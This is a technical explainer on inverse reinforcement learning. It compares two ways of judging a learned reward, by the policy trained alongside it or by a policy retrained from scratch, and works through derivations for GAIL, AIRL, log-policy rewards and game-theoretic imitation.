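# Judging Learned Rewards by Retraining a Policy from Scratch or by the Policy Trained Alongside Them

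## What are the two ways of judging a learned reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers a reward function, a numerical score for behaviour, from an expert's demonstrations. Most modern IRL methods also train a policy, a rule for choosing actions, while they learn the reward. Researchers can judge the learned reward in two ways. One is to compare this policy's performance with the expert's. The other is to hold the reward fixed, use it to train a new policy from random initialisation, and evaluate that policy instead.

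The two ways of judging a reward can give different results. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) points out that a reward may fail to produce the right behaviour in a new policy even though the policy trained alongside it behaves well. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) found such failures in widely used IRL methods, even in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations. The opposite can also happen. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues, 2026), a study of Arctic shipping routes, the policy trained alongside one method's reward reached its destination in only 4.2% of episodes, while new policies trained on that reward reached it in 59.2%.

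### Rewards, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action), a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. When $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a robot that must drive across a city as quickly as possible. The state could be the current intersection, the action a choice of turn, and the reward a penalty for every minute on the road.

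A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return over an episode of $T$ steps is the discounted sum of the rewards it collects,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

and $J(\pi,r)$ will stand for the average of that sum over many episodes. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the search for a policy with a high $J$ by trial and error. The policy acts, the algorithm records the rewards that follow, and it then makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. It can do this without knowing the transition probabilities beforehand.

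Many RL algorithms add an entropy bonus to the reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions, so the bonus pays for randomness:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\, H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big],$$

where $H$ is the entropy and $\alpha>0$ sets its price. Without the bonus, two equally fast routes across the city leave the best policy undetermined, since any mixture of the two is optimal. With it there is a single optimum, which takes each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q^*(s,a)/\alpha)$. Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the best total of reward and bonus available after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Better actions get more probability, and equally good ones get the same amount.

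In IRL, the reward is unknown, and the data are an expert's trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The task is to find a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal, but too many rewards meet this condition. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it doesn't explain why the expert behaves as it does. Maximum-entropy IRL rules out the zero reward by assuming that the expert maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Under a zero reward, the optimal policy would then be as random as possible, unlike the policy of a purposeful expert.

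A large ambiguity remains even so. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and add its change over each step to the reward:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

This is called reward shaping. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving only the potential of the starting state and a term for the final state. No action can change the first, and the second is zero if the final state's potential is zero. The optimal policy is therefore the same under $r$ and $r'$. In the driving example, a shaped reward might add a little for each block nearer the destination and subtract the same amount for each block further away.

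Shaping does change how fast an RL algorithm finds the optimal policy. Sapora and colleagues describe an extreme case in which $\Phi(s)$ equals the best return obtainable from $s$ and the transitions are deterministic. The best action is then the one with the highest immediate reward, so the algorithm doesn't need to look further ahead. A badly chosen potential can make the same task very slow to learn. The usual IRL objective compares the expert's return with the learner's, and shaping leaves the difference unchanged, so the objective doesn't favour a reward that is easy to learn from.

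### The loop

Most methods judge whether a candidate reward explains the expert by comparing the expert with a policy trained on that reward. This gives IRL its characteristic loop, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* as alternating between two updates. The first changes the reward so that the expert's behaviour scores higher relative to the current policy's, and the second changes the policy so that it scores higher under the new reward. The method repeats both updates until the policy's behaviour is close to the expert's. The policy inside this loop is the in-loop policy.

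Methods differ in how much they train the policy between reward updates. Dual methods, which include the classical ones, run RL to completion after every reward update. Primal methods improve the policy only slightly before updating the reward again, which requires much less interaction with the environment.

The best-known primal methods are adversarial. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, trains a discriminator, a classifier that separates the expert's behaviour from the learner's. The discriminator's output becomes the reward, so the policy gets more reward when its behaviour is classified as the expert's. The discriminator then trains on the improved policy's behaviour, and the cycle repeats. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes this as a two-player game, modelled on the generative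 adversarial networks that produce synthetic images.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine (2018), keeps GAIL's adversarial game but builds the discriminator from separate parts. One part is meant to learn the task reward and another a shaping term, so that the learned reward would still work when the environment's dynamics change. GAIL's inventors proposed it as a way to obtain a policy, and its discriminator has no separate reward part.

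### Running the two tests

Both tests need an environment whose true reward the researcher knows but hides from the learning method. A policy's score is its ground-truth return, the total it earns under that true reward. Most of the evidence therefore comes from simulated benchmarks such as walking robots. Real ship voyages have no true reward, so Vaidheeswaran and colleagues instead counted how often a policy reached its goal.

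For the in-loop test, the researcher runs the IRL method to the end, lets the resulting policy act for a number of episodes, and averages its ground-truth return. This takes almost no extra work because the policy already exists.

Retraining takes more work:

1. Stop the loop and freeze the reward, so that its parameters no longer change.
2. Initialise a new policy at random, carrying over nothing from the in-loop policy.
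3. Run RL on the frozen reward until the policy stops improving under it.
4. Score the finished policy by ground-truth return.
5. Repeat with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the initial weights and the chance events of training.

McKinney and colleagues call the two policies the sampler and the relearner. In their small grid environments, they could calculate the optimal policy for the learned reward directly instead of running RL. This is the cleanest form of the test because a bad result cannot come from an RL algorithm failing to optimise the reward. The calculation is not feasible for a simulated robot, so the result there always depends on both the reward and the algorithm.

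Returns differ in scale from one environment to the next, so Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, divide by the expert's:

$$\rho=\frac{J(\pi_{\text{retrained}},\,r_{\text{true}})}{J(\pi_{\text{expert}},\,r_{\text{true}})}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the frozen reward was enough to produce a policy as good as the expert. The ratio can exceed 1, and it can fall below 0 if the true reward takes negative values. It also depends on where the true reward's zero is set. If the expert earns 100 and a random policy earns 80, a ratio of 0.8 means the retrained policy did no better than random. The random policy's score should therefore be reported with the ratio. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues report that random steering reached the goal in 8.9% of episodes. The in-loop policy's ratio should be reported too, because if both ratios are low, the method has failed altogether and the two tests agree.

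Some methods learn a reward without training a policy alongside it, so the in-loop test can't be applied to them. Chen and colleagues propose one such method. In their maze and kitchen tasks, they train a new policy on the learned reward and count its successes. For two harder manipulation tasks, they instead check how well the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. This check takes less compute, but it doesn't show whether a policy that starts from random behaviour could learn anything from the reward.

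### What to settle beforehand

A retraining result depends on several choices, and a researcher who makes them after seeing the scores can move the result a long way.

To retrain a policy from scratch, an evaluator has to choose which reward to freeze. An adversarial method's reward changes with every discriminator update, which is why *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) describes it as non-stationary. Retraining on ten saved versions and reporting the best result would select the reward using the ground-truth return, which the learning method has no access to. With AIRL, the evaluator also has to choose between the discriminator's whole output and the part meant to hold the task reward.

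The RL algorithm also matters. In their robot experiments, McKinney and colleagues retrain with the algorithm that trained the in-loop policy, so a change of algorithm can't explain any gap between the two policies. Ni and colleagues rebuilt AIRL around soft actor-critic, an RL algorithm with an entropy bonus, because the original used a different algorithm from the other methods in their comparison. A useful control is to train one more policy on the true reward with the same algorithm. If that policy also fails, the test provides no evidence about the learned reward.

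The step budget, the number of environment steps that the new policy may use, can bias the test in either direction. With a short budget, a correct but badly shaped reward looks the same as a wrong one. A long budget gives the policy time to find behaviour that the learned reward overrates. With one simple reward in the shipping study, the share of episodes that reached the goal rose to 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%, as the policy learned to loiter in high-reward waters instead of finishing the voyage. Stopping at the peak would have more than doubled the reported success rate. Training until convergence is the stricter rule and suits a frozen reward better, since a user with no access to the true reward would not know when to stop.

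The number of seeds also matters, both for the IRL run that produces the reward and for the RL run that reuses it, because both are random. In their simulated-robot experiment, McKinney and colleagues learned ten rewards for each setting and trained five new policies on each reward, for fifty retraining runs per setting. Many studies use three to five seeds in total, which can be too few. One method in the shipping study had a mean success rate of 35% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, so a single run could look like either a success or a failure.

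### Why anyone wants the reward

The case for learning a reward goes back to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). In a passage that Sapora and colleagues quote, Ng and Russell wrote that the field of RL considers the reward, rather than the policy, to be the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition" of a task.

Route planning shows why succinctness is useful. Suppose a road network has $|S|$ junctions with $|A|$ roads leaving each. A policy copied from drivers bound for one destination stores a choice at every junction, which takes about $|S||A|$ parameters, and it is no use for any other destination. Covering all destinations takes $|S|^2|A|$ parameters. A reward that records how much drivers like or dislike each road needs only $|S||A|$ parameters, and a planner can use it to find the route to any destination.

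Gammelli and colleagues also note that the expert's best policy may not be the best one for a robot with different dynamics, shape or abilities. A robot with shorter legs cannot copy the joint movements of a longer-legged one, but it could learn its own gait from a reward for moving forward. The same holds when the environment changes instead of the robot, for instance when the demonstrations come from a simulator and the robot has to work outside it. Training on the frozen reward in such altered conditions is a transfer test, which is harder than retraining in the same environment. McKinney and colleagues add that even when the task stays the same, someone may later want to train with a stronger RL algorithm or a different network architecture than the one used when the reward was learned.

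None of this matters to a user who needs one policy for one fixed environment. That user can keep the in-loop policy and discard the reward, and the in-loop test measures the policy they will use. McKinney and colleagues accept this, though they deny that such a method has learned a reward. If a user plans to reuse the reward, the in-loop score is at best indirect evidence, because it measures a policy that won't be used in the later training.

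## What reward is left when adversarial training has converged?

A short calculation gives the reward that remains if adversarial training succeeds completely. GAIL, in its usual form, ends with the same reward for every action in every state, so a new policy cannot learn anything from it. AIRL ends with the logarithm of the expert's policy. A new policy can recover the expert's behaviour from this reward, but the reward contains no information about the task beyond that behaviour.

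### The best possible discriminator

Let $d_E(s,a)$ be the fraction of time the expert spends taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$, and let $d_\pi(s,a)$ be the same fraction for the learner. These are the expert's and the learner's densities. The discriminator $D(s,a)$ estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert, and its training maximises

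$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[d_E(s,a)\log D(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Suppose that $D$ can take any value between 0 and 1 at each pair, independently of its values elsewhere. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use this assumption to maximise the sum one pair at a time. (They label the learner's data 1 and the expert's 0, so their $D$ is one minus the $D$ used here.) At each pair, the derivative is zero when

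$$\frac{d_E}{D}-\frac{d_\pi}{1-D}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad D^*(s,a)=\frac{d_E(s,a)}{d_E(s,a)+d_\pi(s,a)}.$$

If the expert visits a state-action pair three times as often as the learner does, $D^*$ is 0.75 at that pair. If the learner matches the expert, their densities are equal, so $D^*$ is 0.5 at every pair they visit. At pairs that neither visits, the formula gives 0/0, and the discriminator's output could be anything.

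GAIL's policy receives the reward $-\log(1-D)$. With the best discriminator, this equals $\log(1+d_E/d_\pi)$, where $d_E$ and $d_\pi$ are the expert's and learner's visitation densities, so the reward is high where the expert goes more often than the learner. Once the densities match, the reward is $\log 2\approx 0.693$ for every action. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine call GAIL's discriminator unsuitable as a reward in the AIRL preprint, *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and Ni and colleagues say that GAIL doesn't recover a reward.

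Retraining on a constant reward can still produce a policy that looks better than random. If episodes have a fixed length, every policy earns the same total reward. But in some simulated robot tasks the episode ends when the robot falls over, so with a reward of 0.693 per step, policies that stay upright longer earn more. A new policy could learn to balance and collect some ground-truth return, even though the frozen reward contains no information about how the expert moved.

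### What the entropy bonus changes

The calculation above assumed that the learner matches the expert exactly. Ho and Ermon's full objective also includes an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, and the learner minimises

$$D_{JS}(d_\pi,d_E)-\alpha H(\pi).$$

The first term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. It equals the best discriminator's score up to a constant. When $\alpha$ is positive, the learner matches the expert a little less closely in order to be more random. It ends up slightly more random than the expert, so the best discriminator can still tell them apart a little, and the reward isn't quite flat.

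Ho and Ermon prove that this leftover reward is exactly enough to reproduce the learner's policy. They treat training as a game over a single function of two things, the learner's density and the cost (the negative of the reward). The proof runs as follows:

1. The function is convex in the density and concave in the cost. The order in which the two sides optimise therefore doesn't matter, and the game has a saddle point, where neither side can improve its position alone.
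2. At the saddle point, the learner's density is the best response to the cost. It would remain so if someone froze the cost.
3. The entropy term makes the function strictly convex in the density, so the best response is unique. RL on the frozen cost, with the same entropy bonus, has to end at the same policy.

Without the bonus, the third step fails because the learner's policy is still a best response to the frozen cost, but no longer the only one. If the cost is constant, for example, every policy is a best response.

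A task with one state and one decision shows how the signal fades. Suppose the expert goes Left 80% of the time and Right 20%. GAIL's objective then has the following saddle points.

| Entropy weight $\alpha$ | Learner's choices, Left/Right | Reward for Left | Reward for Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61/39 | 0.842 | 0.411 |
| 0.1 | 76/24 | 0.720 | 0.605 |
| 0.01 | 79.6/20.4 | 0.696 | 0.682 |
| 0 | 80/20 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

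As the weight $\alpha$ falls, the learner gets closer to the expert and the difference between the two rewards shrinks towards zero; for small $\alpha$ it is about $\alpha\log 4$. Retraining on any of the first three rewards reproduces the learner's choices in that row if the weight comes from the same row, but not with another weight. A user who froze the reward from the third row and retrained with a weight of 0.1 would get a policy that goes Left only 53% of the time.

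In practice, little or no signal is left. Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight to zero in all their tasks except Reacher, in which a robot arm moves to a target. There, with four demonstrations, a weight of 0.001 significantly improved the learner. In the Left/Right task, that weight would leave a difference of about 0.0014 between the two rewards, which the ordinary errors of a neural-network classifier could easily hide. The proof therefore doesn't make GAIL's reward reusable, though it shows that the loss of signal isn't inherent in matching an expert. Ho and Ermon also show that if the method places no restriction or penalty on the cost function, the learner matches the expert exactly even with the entropy bonus, because the reward can take whatever values offset the bonus. GAIL's reward can't do this because it depends only on the ratio of the two densities, which is the same everywhere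 once they match.

### AIRL's two candidate rewards

AIRL avoids the flat reward by building the learner's own action probabilities into the discriminator:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

The algorithm already knows $\pi(a\mid s)$, since it is training that policy, so the network only has to learn $f$. When the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator again outputs one half everywhere. The two terms in the denominator must then be equal:

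$$\exp f(s,a)=\pi_E(a\mid s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad f(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s).$$

Although the output $D$ is as flat as GAIL's, $f$ still differs between actions the expert takes often and those it takes rarely.

Fu and colleagues also give $f$ a second reading, as the expert's advantage function. With an entropy bonus of weight 1, the expert's action probabilities are proportional to $\exp Q^*(s,a)$. To make the probabilities sum to one, divide by $\exp V^*(s)$, where

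$$V^*(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q^*(s,a)$$

is the soft value of the state, the best total of reward and entropy bonus obtainable from it. Taking logarithms gives $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$. This difference is the advantage, and it measures how an action compares with the value of the state in which the expert takes it. Both readings describe the same numbers. The first makes plain that $f$ is a record of the policy, while the second shows how that record relates to the true reward.

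Fu and colleagues tested which function AIRL learns on randomly generated tasks with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 for any action taken in one particular state and 0 elsewhere. When the learned reward could depend on the action, AIRL recovered a shaped advantage function instead of the true reward. To address this, they made the reward part of $f$ depend only on the state. This works under certain conditions, which matter mainly when the environment changes.

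AIRL does not train its policy on $f$ alone. The training reward is

$$\log D(s,a)-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)=f(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s),$$

and at the optimum it is zero for every action, because $f$ and $\log\pi$ are then equal. The second term acts as an entropy bonus, since the average of $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the policy's own actions is its entropy. Plain RL on the training reward is thus the same as RL on $f$ with an entropy bonus of weight 1. A more recent variant keeps this arrangement. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Encoding Dynamic Information in Reward Shaping*, also interpret $f$ as the soft advantage and train on $f-\log\pi$. Their change is to average the shaping term over a learned model of the transitions, where AIRL uses the single next state that happened to occur.

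Someone reusing an AIRL reward can therefore make two mistakes. Freezing the whole training reward, including the final in-loop policy, gives a reward of zero everywhere. Updating $\log\pi$ as the new policy changes, while also using an RL algorithm with its own entropy bonus, counts the bonus twice. The safe choice is to freeze $f$ and add a single entropy bonus of weight 1. Even this depends on convergence, because before the learner matches the expert, $f$ also depends on the current learner.

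### Retraining on the 80/20 expert

In the Left/Right task, AIRL's $f$ at the optimum is $\log 0.8=-0.223$ for Left and $\log 0.2=-1.609$ for Right. A new policy trained on $f$ with entropy weight $\alpha$, also called the temperature, takes each action with probability proportional to

$$\exp\big(f(a)/\alpha\big)=\pi_E(a)^{1/\alpha}.$$

At a temperature of 0.5, for instance, the two probabilities are in the ratio $0.8^2$ to $0.2^2$, or 16 to 1.

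| Frozen reward | Value for Left, Right | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | No bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRL's $f$ | −0.223, −1.609 | 80/20 | 94/6 | always Left |
| AIRL's training reward | 0, 0 | 50/50 | 50/50 | no preference |
| GAIL's reward, trained with $\alpha=0$ | 0.693, 0.693 | 50/50 | 50/50 | no preference |

Counting the bonus twice would amount to a temperature of 2 and give about 67/33.

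Only the temperature of 1 reproduces the expert, but a policy that differs from the expert may still earn more. Suppose the true reward is 1.386 for Left and 0 for Right, so that an expert with an entropy bonus of weight 1 chooses Left 80% of the time. The expert earns 1.109 on average. A policy that always goes Left earns 1.386, or 1.25 times as much as the expert, and the 50/50 policy earns 0.693, or 0.62 times as much as the expert. Ground-truth return alone wouldn't show whether the new policy had reproduced the expert's behaviour.

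The same numbers illustrate the reading of $f$ as an advantage. The soft value of the state is $\log(e^{1.386}+e^0)=\log 5=1.609$. Subtracting it from the true rewards of 1.386 and 0 gives −0.223 and −1.609, which are the values of $f$. With only one state, AIRL has recovered the true reward minus a constant, and the constant does not change the optimal policy. With several states, the amount subtracted varies by state and also depends on the value of the next state, so $f$ may no longer resemble the true reward.

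### The logarithm of a policy as a reward

Retraining with $\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$ as the reward and an entropy bonus of weight 1 returns $\pi_E$, for any policy $\pi_E$ that gives every action a positive probability. This holds in any environment with the same states and actions, whatever its transition probabilities.

To prove this, write down the equation that the soft value must satisfy. It is the formula for $V^*$ above, with $Q^*$ expanded into the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

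$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp\Big(\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\Big)=\log\sum_a\pi_E(a\mid s)\exp\Big(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]\Big).$$

The probabilities $\pi_E(a\mid s)$ sum to one, so the right-hand side is the logarithm of a weighted average of exponentials. It therefore lies between the smallest and largest exponents, which are themselves between $\gamma\min V$ and $\gamma\max V$. This gives $\max V\le\gamma\max V$, so $\max V$ cannot be positive when $\gamma$ is below 1. Similarly, $\min V\ge\gamma\min V$, so $\min V$ cannot be negative, and every state must have soft value zero.

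Since the next state always has value zero, $Q(s,a)=\log\pi_E(a\mid s)$, and the optimal policy $\exp(Q-V)$ is $\pi_E$. The transition probabilities enter the calculation only through the average value of the next state, so they drop out. This is a special case of a theorem in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021). The theorem states that, for a given policy and environment, one can choose any value function and find exactly one reward that produces both that policy and that value function.

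Jeon, Su and colleagues (2020), in *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach the result by another route that shows what the new policy is being trained to do. With $\log\pi_E$ as the reward and a bonus of weight 1, the total that the new policy maximises is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\big(\log\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]=-\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_E(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

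KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. The best total is therefore zero, and the new policy reaches it by copying $\pi_E$ in every state it visits, so RL on this reward amounts to imitating a stored policy.

The log-policy is also an easy reward for RL to optimize, because the best action never depends on what happens later. It is the true reward shaped by the true soft value, which makes it the counterpart, under an entropy bonus, of Sapora and colleagues' extreme case of helpful shaping. A reward of this kind may therefore do better than the true reward in a retraining test that allows few steps.

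The temperature matters more in a task with several states than it did in the Left/Right task. Suppose a driver takes the main road 60% of the time and a side street 40% of the time. The main road leads to a square where the driver uses each of four exits equally often, and the side street has only one way out. Under the log-policy reward, the main road is worth $\log 0.6+\log 0.25=-1.90$ in total and the side street is worth $\log 0.4+\log 1=-0.92$ (ignoring discounting). At temperature 1, the entropy bonus for choosing randomly in the square is $\log 4$, which exactly cancels the $\log 0.25$, so the new policy takes the main road 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, it does so only 36% of the time, and without a bonus it always takes the side street. Lowering the temperature reverses the driver's preference because the reward penalises going to places where the driver's choices vary.

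The log-policy is one member of a large family. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the rewards compatible with an expert's policy are exactly those of the form

$$r(s,a)=\alpha\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')\mid s,a],$$

where $v$ can be any function of the state, subject to a mild technical condition. The last two terms are reward shaping with the potential $-v$. The true reward belongs to this family too, and its $v$ is the true soft value. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to a broad class of continuous states and actions: in one fixed environment, the expert's behaviour determines the reward only up to shaping and changes that have no effect along the expert's own trajectories.

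Cao and colleagues count the numbers in a reward that the expert's policy leaves undetermined. In a road network with 100 junctions and 4 roads leaving each, a reward consists of 400 numbers. The expert's policy supplies only 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities at each junction must sum to one. The other 100 are the values of the junctions, which even perfect knowledge of the policy doesn't determine. Setting them all to zero gives a reward equal to the log-policy.

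These results require an expert that takes every action with nonzero probability, because the log-policy reward of an action with probability zero is minus infinity. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the same ambiguity arises when other strongly convex, differentiable regularisers replace the entropy bonus, but that the theory doesn't cover deterministic experts. From a deterministic expert, we can learn which action is best but not how much better it is than the others.

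Building a log-policy reward doesn't require IRL. Belomestny and colleagues first fit a policy to the demonstrations with supervised learning (behavioural cloning) and take the policy's logarithm as a starting reward. They then add the shaping that minimises the reward's mean square over the expert's states and actions. They describe this as choosing one representative of the compatible rewards, which doesn't remove the ambiguity. A researcher could skip the shaping, freeze the starting reward and retrain a policy on it at temperature 1. If the clone were accurate and RL succeeded, the new policy would match the expert and the reward would pass same-environment retraining.

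Such a pass would be genuine, since a randomly initialised policy would learn the expert's behaviour from the frozen reward. But the reward would be no more succinct or transferable than the policy it came from. For drivers heading to one destination, it would be a table of the log probability that they take each turn at each junction. If a road closed, a policy retrained on that table at temperature 1 would still choose that road as often as the drivers did before it closed.

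## How can the loop produce a good policy without a reusable reward?

An in-loop policy trains on a long sequence of rewards, each chosen to correct its current mistakes, and its parameters retain the effect of every correction. A frozen reward keeps only the last correction, which may not be enough to train a new policy. The theory behind adversarial methods guarantees a good policy at the end of the loop, but not that retraining on the last reward will produce one.

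### Imitation as a game

Sapora and colleagues write IRL as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{f}\;\big[J(\pi_E,f)-J(\pi,f)\big].$$

One player chooses the learner's policy $\pi$, and the other chooses a reward $f$ from an allowed set. The payoff is the expert's lead, which is how much the expert's return exceeds the learner's under $f$. The allowed rewards must be bounded, for example between −1 and 1, or the reward player could enlarge any lead by scaling up the reward.

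A policy that does well in this game is also good under the true reward, as long as the true reward is in the allowed set, even if nobody ever identifies it. If the expert outscores the policy by at most 0.01 under every allowed reward, it does so by at most 0.01 under the true reward too. The reward player only has to find rewards under which the learner scores worse than the expert, and such a reward needn't describe the task.

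Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, turned the game into an algorithm. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features of the state. For a car, these might be its speed and its distance from other cars. The weights are unknown, but none is negative. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a near-optimal policy for the current weights.
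2. Measure how much of each feature this policy collects compared with the expert.
3. Shift weight towards the features on which the policy compares worst.

The algorithm returns a mixture policy, which picks one of the policies from all rounds at random at the start of each episode and follows it to the end. Syed and Schapire prove that the mixture's true return is at least the expert's, up to a small error, given enough rounds and demonstrations. It can be higher, because a policy that collects more of every feature than the expert has a higher return under any non-negative weights. The number of rounds needed grows only with $\ln k$. The theorem gives no guarantee about the weights from the last round.

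### What the guarantees cover

Syed and Schapire's algorithm is a dual method, since it optimises the policy fully in every round. Its weight update is a no-regret algorithm, which means that its average payoff over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. Write $U(\pi,f)$ for the expert's lead. Since $\pi_t$ is optimal for $f_t$, the expert can't beat it under that reward, so $U(\pi_t,f_t)\le 0$. No-regret then means that no fixed reward would have done much better on average:

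$$\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}U(\pi_t,f)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}U(\pi_t,f_t)+\varepsilon\;\le\;\varepsilon\qquad\text{for every allowed }f.$$

The left-hand side is how much better the expert performs than the mixture, so the guarantee applies to the policies' average performance. Syed and Schapire add that at least one policy in the mixture must meet the guarantee on its own. That policy was optimal for its own round's reward, so at least one reward in the sequence has an optimal policy that meets the guarantee. But that round need not be the last, and identifying it would require knowing the true reward.

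Primal methods reverse the roles. In the version that *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) analyses, a no-regret algorithm updates the policy, and $f_t$ is the reward under which the current policy trails the expert by most. The expert's own policy would have a lead of zero against it in every round, so the no-regret policies have an average lead close to zero:

$$\min_t\max_f U(\pi_t,f)\;\le\;\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}U(\pi_t,f_t)\;\le\;\varepsilon.$$

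The procedure returns the best iterate, which is the policy with the smallest worst-case lead. This policy is nearly as good as the expert under every allowed reward.

The proof doesn't depend on which policy is optimal for $f_t$. The method selected $f_t$ because $\pi_t$ does badly under it, and if the expert scores even slightly higher than $\pi_t$ under $f_t$, then $\pi_t$ isn't optimal for it. A new policy trained on $f_t$ until convergence would move towards whatever behaviour scores highest under $f_t$, which may be neither the expert's nor the in-loop policy's.

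GAIL and AIRL are further from any guarantee. They take small steps for both players, and users normally keep the last policy instead of searching for the best one from training. The theory also needs a no-regret algorithm for the policy, which *Of Moments and Matching* concedes can be hard to provide. Sapora and colleagues conclude that dual methods are better for retraining because these methods retrain the policy in every round. They cite successful uses of classical IRL in robotics and computer vision, though it may need too much interaction with the environment to be practical for larger problems.

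### Circling an 80/20 expert

Take again a task with one decision and an expert who goes Left 80% of the time. Allow only rewards that give $x$ for Left and $-x$ for Right, with $x$ between −1 and 1. The expert earns $0.6x$ on average, and a learner who goes Left with probability $p$ earns $(2p-1)x$. The expert's lead is therefore

$$2x(0.8-p).$$

At $p=0.8$ the lead is zero for every $x$, so the learner can't do better in the game. But without an entropy bonus, no fixed $x$ makes 80/20 the only optimal policy. If $x$ is positive, the best policy always goes Left, and if it is negative, the best policy always goes Right. If $x$ is zero, all policies are equally good.

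Small alternating updates make $p$ and $x$ circle around the solution. While $p$ is below 0.8, the reward update raises $x$, and a positive $x$ raises $p$. When $p$ reaches 0.8, $x$ is still positive, so $p$ overshoots. Only then does $x$ start to fall. With very small steps of equal size and a start at $p=0.7$ and $x=0$, one cycle looks like this:

| Point in the cycle | In-loop policy's chance of Left | Reward $x$ | Optimal policy if $x$ is frozen |
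|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 0 | no preference |
| One quarter | 80% | 0.1 | always Left |
| Half | 90% | 0 | no preference |
| Three quarters | 80% | −0.1 | always Right |

The in-loop policy averages 80/20 over the cycle and matches the expert exactly at two points. The reward is furthest from zero at those points, so retraining on it there fails to reproduce the expert. If the true reward is 1.386 for Left and 0 for Right, as before, the retrained policy earns 1.25 times the expert's return when the researcher takes the reward from one of the points, and nothing when it comes from the other.

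Optimising the policy fully in each round doesn't solve this on its own, because the policy then jumps between always Left and always Right. A round of always Right raises $x$ four times as much as a round of always Left lowers it, so there are about four Left rounds for each Right round. The mixture of these policies goes Left 80% of the time, in line with the theory, but no single policy in it does.

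An entropy bonus of weight 1 changes the optimal policy for a given $x$ to

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}},$$

which equals 0.8 when $x=\tfrac12\log 4\approx 0.693$. Now one reward has the expert's policy as its unique optimum, and a dual method can find it. Start at $x=0$, optimise the policy fully, add $2(0.8-p)$ to $x$, and repeat. The reward goes through 0, 0.600, 0.663 and 0.683, while the policy goes Left 50%, 76.9%, 79.0% and 79.7% of the time. Retraining on the final reward with the same bonus gives 80/20.

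With the bonus, fully optimising the in-loop policy in every round makes it the only optimal policy for that round's reward, so the in-loop and retraining tests agree even if training stops early. In this small task, alternating updates with the bonus also settle at 0.693, because the bonus damps the cycle, but the two tests can disagree before the updates settle. GAIL's reward couldn't settle there, because it is flat at a perfect match.

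### Forgetting earlier corrections

Real tasks have many states, and the reward is usually a neural network, so the last reward can also fail in other ways. Fu and colleagues observe that IRL methods often learn a reward that explains behaviour only near the current policy. The reward can lose the signal it gave to an earlier policy, which makes it hard to train a new policy from scratch on the final reward.

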